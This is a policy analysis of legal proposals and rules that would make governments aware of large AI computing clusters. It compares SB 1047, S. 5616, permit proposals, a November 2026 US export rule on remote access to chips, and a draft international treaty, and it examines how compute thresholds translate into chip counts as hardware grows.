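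The $100 million condition made the test depend on market prices. A run of 10^26 operations on H100 chips, in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization, takes about 70 million chip-hours. It would cost $105 million at $1.50 per chip-hour, but about $95 million at $1.35. The same run could therefore trigger the checks one month and not the next. The bill also left the cost estimate to the developer, although the operator had to make the checks. A cautious operator would probably have checked every customer with a large lease, which would have avoided the problem but created some unnecessary paperwork.

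The fines for operators were small, at up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a $10 million cap on the total for related violations. The first fine would have been at most 0.05% of the cost of a $100 million training run. The Attorney General could also have asked a court for an injunction, which might have worried a cloud company more.

The fixed cluster thresholds in SB 1047 and S. 5616 are a weakness of both bills. Under SB 1047, California's Government Operations Agency would have updated the thresholds for covered models every year from 2027, but not the cluster threshold of 10^20 OP/s. S. 5616 would have required the Commerce Secretary to recommend changes to the model definition at least every two years, but it had no similar provision for data centers. The order handled this better because it required the Secretary to update the definition of a large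 cluster regularly.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024 (CalMatters, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). Exactly a year later, he signed a successor, SB 53 (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). An analysis for the California Assembly (2025) called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". It applies to developers, with the fullest duties on those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and does not carry over SB 1047's duties on cluster operators.

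### Permits for hardware

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, proposed permits instead of reports. It wrote model legislation, a draft with no legal force that members of Congress can copy from. The center's *Release* (2024) on the first version, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, lists "hardware monitoring, analysis, and reporting" among the main provisions.

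According to *RTFB*, the blogger thezvi's section-by-section reading of much of that version, "high-concern" AI would have required four separate permits, for hardware, training, model weights and deployment. A hardware permit would have covered one specific collection of machines, so substantially changing or expanding it would have required a new application. Officials would have judged the application on cybersecurity, protection against physical theft, and the plan for identifying and controlling customers.

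A permit requirement gives the government much of the information a registry would, along with the power to refuse. But the draft's requirement applied to high-concern AI, a category based on what a system can do. A large cluster not used for such AI would apparently have needed no permit, so the permits would not have provided a complete list of clusters. The draft would also have required developers to register their training plans in advance for any "medium-concern" system, initially one that used at least 10^24 operations. The plans would have included the location and any cloud services involved, which would have revealed some clusters indirectly, at a training threshold a hundred times lower than the order's.

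Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the draft an unconstitutional "system of prior restraint", meaning that people would need the government's permission before acting. Thezvi thought Duffield was raising a false alarm, but worried about how many applications companies would have to file in ordinary business, and about officials denying permits to companies they disliked. Both worries apply much less to a registry, because an owner that adds chips in several stages would only have to update its entry and could switch on the new machines without waiting for approval.

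In 2025 the Center for AI Policy published a revised version, the Responsible AI Act. The group's *Model Legislation* (2025) still lists hardware monitoring as one of its policies. Its announcement (Center for AI Policy, 2025) describes minimum standards for physical security, cybersecurity and know-your-customer checks at AI data centers, but does not mention a duty to register the data centers.

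### Bills that regulate developers

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), the most prominent federal proposal of 2026, appears to place no duties on cluster owners unless they also develop models. Its stated purpose is federal oversight of "the development and deployment of frontier artificial intelligence". It would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

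The bill grew out of a longer discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of that draft lists defined terms including "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident", "foundation model", "frontier developer", "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", but has no entry for a computing cluster or data center. The list may be incomplete, but a bill that imposed duties on cluster owners would almost certainly need to define "cluster".

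The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, also regulates developers. An earlier framework from Sen. Blumenthal's office calls for companies that develop powerful or high-risk models to register and provide information about those models, but it doesn't call for an inventory of hardware.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill-tracking entry, showed no action as of September 2026 beyond the bill's introduction on July 23 and its referral to two House committees. The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, about two months after the November 2026 elections. If the bill hasn't passed by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Supporters of a federal cluster registry already need a new bill or an amendment to another one, because S. 5616 has expired.

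### Registration, purchase notices and customer checks

To see how the drafts differ, suppose a US cloud company buys 120,000 H100 chips and installs them as one cluster in Virginia. It rents the whole cluster for two months to a US startup, which uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model.

| Draft | What the government learns about the cluster | What it learns about the startup from the cloud company |
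|---|---|---|
| Senators' framework | The chip seller reports the purchase | The cloud company vets the startup and reports its usage |
| S. 5616 | The cloud company reports the location and its own name | Nothing, because the startup is a US person |
| SB 1047, had the cluster been in California | Nothing, unless the Attorney General asks for records | The Attorney General can ask for the startup's identity, its purpose and the cloud company's assessment |

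All three texts took at least one of their numbers from Executive Order 14110. Registration would give a government the location of the machines, while customer checks would provide information about who is using them. A purchase notice would come earliest, possibly months before the cluster is running, but can soon be out of date. An amendment submitted in the U.S. House (2025) would address outdated information for licensed chip exports by requiring license holders to promptly report credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the location in the license application, had gone to a different user, or had been the target of tampering.

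Of the three duties, registration is the easiest to defend as a light burden, since owners already know where their machines are and how many they have. S. 5616 would have been more useful if it had also required owners to report capacity. Purchase notices would then have given the government a way to find owners that had failed to register. Customer checks take more work, because operators must repeat them for each new tenant, and they require operators to ask customers how they plan to use the machines. SB 1047 reduced that work by limiting the checks to customers large enough to train a covered model, and S. 5616 would have benefited from a similar limit.

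## What does the export rule of November 2026 require of data center operators?

While those bills stalled or expired, the executive branch imposed customer checks on some data centers through export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. It is an interim final rule, so companies must comply now. The bureau is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and may still change the rule.

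The rule responds to a gap in earlier controls. Those controls kept Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but apparently did not stop them from renting the same chips in data centers elsewhere. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how chip imports rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where companies built data centers to sell computing power to Chinese customers. A press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. ("Super Intelligence", or SI, is the term that US agencies now use for AI, following an executive order.)

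Under the rule, Section 744.24 requires a license before a foreign data center gives certain customers a large amount of computing power. Section 743.10 requires monthly reports on chips going to US companies in five countries. Neither section requires an operator to report a cluster just because it is large.

### When a data center needs a license

Section 744.24 covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. A company needs a license to export these items, reexport them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country if it knows they are destined for a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to restricted companies. That is the combined rating of about 758 H100 chips. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that the items are destined for such a data center.

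A company is restricted for this purpose if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5. This group consists of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China (with Hong Kong), Russia and Iran. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany is therefore restricted too.

The threshold counts only the capacity that restricted companies can use. An operator with 100,000 H100 chips and no restricted customers doesn't need a license under this section, but an operator that rents 1,000 H100 chips to a Chinese company does. The rule combines the capacity of linked data centers, so the second operator could not avoid the requirement by splitting the 1,000 chips between two connected sites.

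Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the rule is less clear on whether an operator must add up the capacity it provides to separate restricted customers. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 7 million TPP, neither exceeds the 12 million threshold, but together they do. A cautious operator would apply the threshold to all its restricted customers combined.

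The requirement also covers indirect access. BIS explains that this includes cases where a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a restricted company, helps train them, or provides models to it. Read literally, the provision of models might include a French developer that rents a large cluster in Norway and sells the use of its finished model to one company in Shanghai, even if that company accounts for a tiny share of the model's use. BIS would help operators by stating how much of the developer's capacity counts in such a case.

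BIS will review applications case by case, and no license exceptions are available unless BIS provides otherwise. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports a presumption of denial for most physical shipments of advanced chips to China and the other embargoed countries. On paper, a Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of renting an advanced chip's computing power than of buying the chip.

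### Changes of use after delivery

An operator may need a license for machines it installed long ago. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a "transfer (in-country)", even if the machines stay in the same room under the same operator. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this applies to anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it. US-headquartered companies that run data centers abroad get no exception.

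Suppose an operator in Norway installs 2,000 H100 chips for European tenants, which requires no license. If it wants to lease 1,000 of them to a Chinese company's German subsidiary two years later, it must first obtain a license. It could also need a license if a Chinese company bought one of its large tenants.

According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier that ships covered items without a license must tell the recipient that providing restricted companies with more than 12 million TPP will require a license. The supplier must also say that whoever uses or transfers the items for this purpose has to obtain it. An operator that receives this notice would have difficulty claiming later that it didn't know about the requirement. But the notice may not make clear who should apply when a leasing firm owns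 the chips and another company runs them, because BIS refers to "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer".

### The 90-day period for existing services

Data centers that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies before BIS published the rule must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that filing an application by then is not enough. An operator that applies promptly could still miss the deadline if BIS takes too long to decide.

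The rule does not define "significant volume". A&O Shearman and WilmerHale expect it to mean more than 12 million TPP. This reading is sensible because any other number would create two thresholds for the same service.

BIS warns only that an operator that continues without a license may "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale observes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the license would lift, and an operator that continues an existing service has not shipped anything or changed how its machines are used. The practical threat is probably the loss of future chip supplies, which would be serious for a company that plans to expand but less so for one that already has all the chips it needs.

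### Customer records

The rule also gives chip suppliers a reason to ask how data centers screen their customers. A supplier that wants to show it did not know of a restricted use must obtain enough information about the data center's know-your-customer checks and be able to provide that information to BIS. The checks must cover whether anyone located or headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.

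If the data center can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. An operator that keeps no customer records may therefore have trouble buying chips, even if all its customers are permitted.

The screening is broader than the license requirement, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A company based in Singapore with a controlling shareholder who lives in China might not be a restricted company, but the operator would still have to identify that shareholder. National Law Review reports that BIS wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spinoffs. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators may have to amend their contracts to require tenants to disclose their own customers.

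S. 5616 would have required cloud providers to identify foreign customers regardless of transaction size. The November rule relies on suppliers to demand customer checks, which works best while a data center is still buying hardware. In both cases, a company keeps the records of the checks. BIS does not regularly receive a list of a data center's customers, but it can ask the supplier for the information the supplier collected.

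### The filing for recommender systems

An operator doesn't need a license to serve restricted companies that use the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system". The definition covers tools that only rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees next. It excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software.

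The exclusion depends on an online report to BIS under section 744.24(b)(2), according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The exporter, reexporter or transferor has to submit the report, so an operator that changes the use of machines it already holds would apparently have to file one itself.

The report is the closest thing in section 744.24 to a reporting duty, but it covers only one kind of use by one group of customers. It also requires the operator to vouch for exclusive use, which may be difficult to observe. The same chips can rank videos in the morning and train a language model in the afternoon, and the word "exclusively" means the second use would end the exclusion.

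### Monthly reports on chips in five countries

The rule separately requires a license to send advanced chips to, or transfer them within, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a heightened risk that buyers there will divert them. This requirement applies whatever the chips are for. It does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, as long as someone files monthly reports under section 743.10. Each report must give:

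- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents;
- the ultimate destination and any additional end users;
- the chip's or server's export classification;
- the product name and stock number;
- the TPP;
- the quantity;
- the date of the transaction.

The reports are due by the first business day of the following month, so a company that ships servers on the last day of a month may have to report them the next day.

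Law firms disagree about who must file. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts the duty on the US-headquartered recipients. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it on the exporter, reexporter or transferor, A&O Shearman on the exporter, and WilmerHale on the supplier. The last three firms are almost certainly right, because Katten's statement is a single line in a list of key points and the report contains information a seller would have on its invoice. A data center operator would still have to file when it is the exporter, for example if a US cloud company ships servers from its own warehouse to its own site in Malaysia.

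These reports resemble the purchase notices in the senators' framework of April 2024. Over time, BIS could add up the reports to estimate how many advanced chips US companies have received in the five countries since November 2026. The reports would not show which chips are networked into a cluster, how much power the site uses, or what US companies had installed there before the rule.

### What BIS learns about clusters

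The following table applies the rule to five hypothetical data centers that are buying new H100 chips.

| Data center | Requirement | What BIS receives |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips in Texas, for any customers | None | Nothing |
| 100,000 chips in Norway, for European tenants | The supplier obtains information on customer checks | Nothing, unless BIS asks the supplier |
| 1,000 chips in Norway, for a Chinese company | License under section 744.24 | A license application |
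| 10,000 chips in Malaysia, for a US company's own use | Monthly reports under section 743.10 | The details of each shipment |
| 10,000 chips in Malaysia, for a Malaysian company's own use | License to send chips to Malaysia | A license application |

The rule does not cover the Texas data center because its chips have never left the United States. National Law Review points out that the export regulations define an in-country transfer as a change within a *foreign* country, and that BIS refers throughout to foreign data centers. Even if the Texas operator rented all 100,000 chips to a Chinese company, section 744.24 would not require a license. BIS might therefore know much more about a US company's few thousand chips in Malaysia than about its largest cluster at home.

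This makes sense for an export control, since the rule is meant to keep certain foreign companies from using US technology abroad. But it also means the rule can't replace the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110, which covered clusters regardless of their customers. In the Norwegian examples, BIS learns about the data center with 1,000 chips but not the one with 100,000.

BIS could still get useful information from license applications. To decide them case by case, it will presumably need to know where a data center is, who the restricted customers are and how much capacity they would use. By February 2027, it may know fairly well which foreign operators openly serve Chinese AI companies on a large scale. The applications will not cover operators that conceal their restricted customers or decide to drop them.

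### The rescinded data center authorization

An earlier export rule would have given BIS broader information. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a license to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for close allies and for small orders. It also offered data center companies two kinds of advance approval, known as Data Center Validated End User authorizations, which Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes:

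- A *universal* authorization would have let a company from the United States or certain allied countries build data centers in most of the world without further licenses, if it kept at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and those countries.
- A *national* authorization would have let a company from any country not under an arms embargo build data centers in specified locations, up to a specified scale.

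Both required reports to BIS. BIS would have needed figures on where a company kept its chips, including those in the United States, to check the 75% condition, and figures on the capacity at each approved location to check a national authorization. Such reports would have been closer to a cluster inventory than anything in the November 2026 rule, though only for companies that chose to apply.

The reports never became routine because BIS announced, two days before the Diffusion Rule's compliance date of May 15, 2025, that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removes the Diffusion Rule and both data center authorizations. BIS kept its general Validated End User program.

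### May BIS regulate computing as a service?

Whether the license requirement lasts may depend on whether export law can cover rented computing power. Export law traditionally covers goods, software and technology that someone sends abroad, and a tenant that rents computing power receives none of these.

BIS used to hold that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations. It gave this advice in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's reason, quoted by WilmerHale, was that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

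In May 2025, BIS took a step toward regulating such services with a policy statement, which Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) summarizes. BIS called it a red flag to supply chips or services to cloud providers that train models for companies from China or other embargoed countries. But BIS was concerned about possible use for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, and the statement did not require a license for every large customer.

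BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind BIS's regulations, to remote access through cloud services. The bill has some support in both parties but will expire with the current Congress in January unless it becomes law first. WilmerHale infers from BIS's support that the agency thought it needed a change in the statute. The inference is reasonable, but agencies also support bills to remove doubt about powers they believe they already have.

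BIS now calls section 744.24 "a logical extension of existing controls". The license is for the chips and servers, but whether a supplier or operator needs one depends on how the computing power is used. BIS also relies on its rule of October 2023, which required a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. In its view, this phrase always covered exports on behalf of a remote user that takes more than 50% of a data center's total computing power. It advises companies that violated this requirement to disclose the violation voluntarily.

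BIS's case is strongest for new shipments, because export controls have long depended on what the recipient will do with an item, and "computing for a Chinese company" is one such use. The case is weaker for machines already abroad, because BIS must treat a new rental contract as a transfer of hardware that hasn't moved. However, its regulations already defined a transfer to include a change of end use, which helps its case.

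The claim about 2023 is the hardest to defend. BIS did not explain in the 2023 rule that remote users counted, and operators had two published opinions suggesting that their service was lawful. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable", which seems too mild. The claim can be reconciled with the older advice, since a chip seller might export hardware "for" a Chinese company even though the cloud provider exports nothing to it. But even if a court accepted BIS's reading, punishing an operator for relying on the agency's own guidance would be unfair.

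If a challenge to the treatment of cloud services succeeded, the monthly reports would probably stay in place, because they apply to physical shipments of chips, which BIS clearly has the power to regulate.

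## Which clusters do the technical triggers catch?

The export rule sets its threshold at 12 million TPP, while Executive Order 14110 used 10^20 OP/s. Converting both into H100 chips makes them easier to compare. For the order, the conversion is the threshold divided by the chip's peak speed without sparsity:

- 16-bit: 10^20 ÷ (989.5 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 chips
- 8-bit: 10^20 ÷ (1,979 × 10^12) ≈ 50,500 chips

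The order did not specify a numerical precision, so an owner with 75,000 H100s in one cluster could have disputed whether the duty applied. At the H100's 8-bit speed with sparsity, about 25,300 chips would have been enough to trigger the duty, but BIS's 2024 proposal ruled out that reading.

Because the order referred to capacity for training AI, the better reading depends on the precision developers train at. In 2023, 16-bit was the natural choice. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the research institute's database of AI data centers, now says that, to the institute's knowledge, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers without sparsity. If a threshold doesn't specify a precision, the number of chips needed to reach it can therefore halve without any amendment.

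The export rule avoids this problem by using TPP. Its threshold of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each. The order's threshold, at 16 bits, is 1.6 billion TPP, about 130 times as much. For comparison, the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule had an exception for small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year, Mondaq reports. That is about 1,700 H100s.

### The same thresholds in newer chips

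Faster chips reduce the number needed to reach each threshold. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's site data, lists a CoreWeave data center in Norway with an estimated 20,096 NVIDIA B200 chips, equivalent to 50,773 H100s. One B200 is therefore equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, or 5 × 10^15 OP/s at 8 bits. Reaching 10^20 OP/s takes 20,000 B200s at 8 bits, or 40,000 at 16 bits if the chip's speed halves as the H100's does. Reaching the export threshold takes at most 300 B200s.

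The Norwegian data center just passes 10^20 OP/s at 8 bits, but Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, China, which has many more chips in the same data, does not. Zhangbei has an estimated 213,211 H20s, a slower chip that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market. They equal only 31,885 H100s, which is below the threshold at either precision. A trigger based on the number of chips would catch Zhangbei before the Norwegian site.

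The Chinese site may still be important. Pilz and colleagues point out that an H20 can match an H100 on some inference work (running finished models for users) because its memory is fast, even though it has about a seventh of the raw speed. A threshold in OP/s reflects training capacity reasonably well but can badly understate capacity for serving users.

### Five triggers compared

The legal duties attached to these triggers range from filing a report to getting a license, but the table compares only the hardware tests. Its last row comes from a 2025 draft treaty by MIRI, which also commented on BIS's proposal.

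| Text | Capacity | Networking | Location | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^20 OP/s | Over 100 Gbit/s | A single data center | 101,000 at 16-bit; 50,500 at 8-bit |
| BIS proposal (2024) | Over 10^20 OP/s, without sparsity | Over 300 Gbit/s | No condition | Same |
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | At least 10^20 OP/s | Over 100 Gbit/s | No condition | Same |
| Export rule (November 2026) | Over 12 million TPP available to restricted companies | No speed condition | One foreign data center, or several linked ones | 758 |
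| MIRI draft treaty (2025) | Over 16 H100-equivalents | Over 25 Gbit/s, or networked to work together | No networking needed if the chips are in one place | Over 16 |

### The draft treaty's threshold of 16 chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. Members would have to locate existing AI chips, and anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster could keep them only in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Based on the estimate for Colossus, 100,000 cost about $3.5 billion, including the rest of their hardware.

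*Article II* on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website gives the definitions. Two eight-chip H100 servers in a building are exactly at the limit, and adding a third exceeds it.

The 16-H100 threshold makes more sense alongside the draft's training limits, which would ban runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. At 40% utilization, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 operations in 18 days and 10^24 in five years. An owner just under the threshold could therefore complete an unmonitored run above 10^22 operations within weeks, but would need years of continuous running to exceed 10^24.

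Scher and colleagues argue for low limits because nobody knows how much training compute would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting a threshold too high would be far more harmful than setting it too low. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the thresholds are also meant to exclude most household and personal use, and that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs.

The margin above household computers would shrink quickly as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues estimate that efficiency triples each year, close to the rate MIRI cited in its comment to BIS. To keep the same assurance, inspectors would have to lower the cluster threshold at the same rate, and it would drop below a single H100 in about two and a half years. This is one reason the draft also restricts research on AI algorithms. Without that restriction, Scher and colleagues expect consumer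 computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible.

Sixteen chips is much too low a trigger for an ordinary reporting duty. A cluster of that size would need about 500 years to perform 10^26 operations, the order's threshold for models. The draft's examples of covered clusters include "every supercomputer", and many university departments and small companies would also have to register. The threshold is defensible only if one accepts the case for banning runs above 10^24 operations, a limit that developers have already passed. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took four times that many operations.

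### Does the networking condition still exclude anything?

The networking condition is probably meant to leave out large collections of chips that can't work efficiently on one model. Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*, an older dataset, notes that some owners build clusters without the networking that the most demanding AI work needs.

At 10^20 OP/s, however, neither a 100 nor a 300 Gbit/s threshold is likely to exclude many clusters built for AI. The 400 Gbit/s network cards of the H100's generation exceed both. A cluster with 200 Gbit/s links exceeds the order's threshold but may not exceed the one BIS proposed. BIS did not say whether to count each link separately or add up all the links from a machine, and a server with eight 200 Gbit/s cards has 1,600 Gbit/s in total. The draft treaty is clearer, since it adds up the bandwidth between separate servers.

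An owner can also replace a slow network, so a cluster that fails the test one year could pass it the next with the same chips. Pilz and colleagues put the cost of replacement at roughly 10% to 20% of the cost of the whole system, and for that reason they kept poorly networked systems in their dataset.

The networking condition is still useful because it separates machines that share a fast network from machines that only share an owner. Suppose a landlord's building contains three halls, each with 40,000 H100s and its own network, and no fast links between them. Together they pass 10^20 OP/s at 16 bits, but the order would have treated them as three smaller clusters. BIS's proposal had no location condition, so networking would have been the only limit on which machines to add together. A low threshold such as 100 Gbit/s is enough to make this distinction, and raising it to 300 Gbit/s mostly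 gives owners a reason to argue about how to measure links.

### How many clusters are above 10^20 OP/s?

No public dataset gives a complete count. The figures below combine two datasets that cover different units. Through March 2025, Pilz and colleagues counted systems that were each on a single campus. The 2026 figure comes from Epoch AI's current database, which counts sites. A site's buildings can be up to about 10 kilometers apart and may not be networked together, so one site may contain several clusters.

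| Year | Known above 10^20 OP/s at 16-bit | Known above 10^20 OP/s at 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 0 or 1 | 1 to 4 |
| 2025 | At least 1 | At least 2 |
| 2026 | At least 6 sites | At least 7 sites, probably dozens |

The zeros for 2023 are inferred from electricity use. Pilz and colleagues found that AI systems first exceeded 100 megawatts in 2024. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that reproduces the 25 largest entries in the older dataset, lists each cluster of 100,000 H100s at over 140 megawatts, and earlier chips needed more power for the same performance. The only entry that uses under 100 megawatts and still passes at 8 bits is an Oracle cluster of 65,536 H200s, chips that NVIDIA did not ship until 2024.

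Colossus opened in August 2024 with 100,000 H100s. At 16 bits that is 0.99 × 10^20 OP/s, about 1% short of the threshold. The dataset also lists two other clusters of exactly 100,000 H100s, one for Meta and one for Microsoft and OpenAI. If all three clusters were running that year, whether their owners had to report them would have depended on the precision used. Colossus had doubled in size by March 2025 and was then over the threshold at either precision.

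Several more sites were probably above the threshold by late 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that 13 large US sites held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, an average of 190,000 each. The table includes only Colossus and the Norwegian site for that year, because an average doesn't show how many sites were above the threshold.

For 2026 the margin is much larger. According to Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*, the five largest sites by computing power hold between 769,000 and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents each. The largest is Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The original Colossus brings the count to six. The database's other 94 sites average about 120 megawatts of computing equipment, nearly three times as much as the Norwegian site, so "dozens" seems a fair guess at 8 bits, although the Zhangbei site shows that a site can use a lot of electricity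 without being fast.

These figures are all minimums. Pilz and colleagues estimated that they had captured only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025. They covered 43% of the H100s that Meta reportedly owned, but under 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. A large cluster of Google's own chips could easily be missing from the early years. Epoch AI estimates that its current database covers 45% of global AI computing capacity as of November 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 78%. Some of the increase in the table therefore reflects better data, but that can't explain why the largest known system grew from 200,000 to 1,475,000 H100-equivalents in under two years.

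### What growth does to a fixed threshold

Pilz and colleagues found that the capacity of leading systems doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5 times a year. A fixed threshold therefore equals a shrinking share of the leading system's capacity. At 16 bits, a cluster needed 50% of that capacity to reach 10^20 OP/s in March 2025, and needs about 7% in late 2026. If the leading system reaches 2 × 10^22 OP/s in 2030, as Pilz and colleagues project, 0.5% will be enough.

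The recent pace has been faster than 2.5 times a year. *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis of Epoch AI's data, reports that the computing power of the largest site has been doubling every seven months.

Whether this is a problem depends on the threshold's purpose. A government that wants reports from only the few largest owners would have to raise the threshold by a factor of about 2.5 each year. To cover every cluster able to train a model of a given capability, it would instead have to lower the threshold by a factor of three each year, on the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. After two years, the two thresholds would differ by a factor of more than 50. A fixed threshold would lie between them. It would meet neither aim exactly, but it would miss each by less than the policy designed for the other.

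### Fixed, indexed or updated by an agency

A fixed number is simple because an owner can check a planned cluster against it years before construction, and no official has to do anything. The main objection is that it will cover a growing number of ordinary machines.

The order's test was based on what a cluster could do, so a scientific computer that spent all its time on physics simulations could still have counted. In March 2025, El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of the performance of Colossus at 16 bits, or about 0.44 × 10^20 OP/s. Even at 8 bits, it stays just under the threshold of 10^20 OP/s. Europe's JUPITER has 23,536 of NVIDIA's GH200 chips and Switzerland's Alps has 10,752, according to State of AI's *Compute Index*, so both are well below the threshold. But Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading public systems grew 1.9 times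 a year. At that rate, a successor to El Capitan would have reached the threshold at 16 bits around mid-2026.

Cloud companies would face the same issue with clusters that only run finished models for customers. A hardware test can't exclude these clusters, because the same machines could train a model the following week. Including them does little harm if owners must report only location and capacity, and the form is a small burden for an owner with a billion dollars of chips. The objection would be much stronger if the trigger also brought customer checks or a license requirement, or if the threshold were a few hundred chips. Alps has about 14 times the computing power of the export rule's threshold. It falls outside that rule only because the rule counts just the capacity available to restricted companies.

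A threshold indexed to the size of the leading system would rise automatically as that system grew. Pilz and colleagues used a 1% cutoff of this kind for their dataset. It was below 1,000 H100-equivalents until August 2024 and had reached 2,000 by March 2025, mainly because one company built Colossus. If a law used such a threshold, a competitor's project could suddenly change an owner's duties. The government would also need to know the size of the leading system, which is part of the information the reports are supposed to provide.

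The alternative is a fixed rate of increase, but its effect depends heavily on the starting point. If the order's threshold of 10^20 had grown by a factor of 2.5 each year from October 2023, it would have reached about 1.6 × 10^21 OP/s three years later. No site in Epoch AI's current database would meet that threshold at 16 bits, not even Colossus 2, and only three would at 8 bits. A rate that looked sensible in 2023 would have left the registry nearly empty as companies began to build very large clusters.

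The third option is to let an agency change the number, as the order did. An agency can respond to changes that no formula covers, such as the move from 16-bit to 8-bit training. It can also judge which of the reports it already has are useful. But it may not act, or may act mainly to please the companies that have to report. BIS took more than ten months to propose its first revision of the cluster trigger, and left the capacity figure at 10^20.

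On balance, a threshold that the agency can update, but that otherwise stays fixed, looks best for a simple inventory. The statute would set the threshold in TPP, or in 8-bit OP/s without sparsity, and the agency would review it every year and give owners notice before changing it. If the agency neglected these reviews, the government would get more reports than it needs, whereas with a threshold that rose automatically, the same neglect could leave it with hardly any.

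## What does a facility report show that a model report does not?

A cluster's owner files a facility report when the cluster triggers a reporting duty, and a developer files a model report when a model does. Executive Order 14110 called for both, so its two clauses can be compared directly.

| | Facility report | Model report |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | Owners of large clusters, including those with no models | Developers of large models, including those with no hardware |
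| Location | Required | Not required |
| Total computing power | Required | Not required |
| Training | Nothing | Ongoing and planned training of models above 10^26 operations |
| Purpose | Nothing | Development of a general-purpose model with possible dangerous uses |
| Safety and security | Nothing | Red-team results, and protection of the training process and weights |
| Experiments and smaller models | The hardware only | Nothing |
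| Serving users | The hardware only | Nothing |

The order did not expressly require developers to report a model's exact training compute. But a developer has to estimate that figure to know whether the model has passed the threshold, and BIS could have asked for it.

A company that owns a large cluster and has declared no model would appear in the government's records only through a facility report. Such companies may hold a lot of hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Likely uses of the rest include language models from smaller companies, recommender systems, and models for images, biology and robotics. Epoch AI calls these estimates more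 tentative than its usual work.

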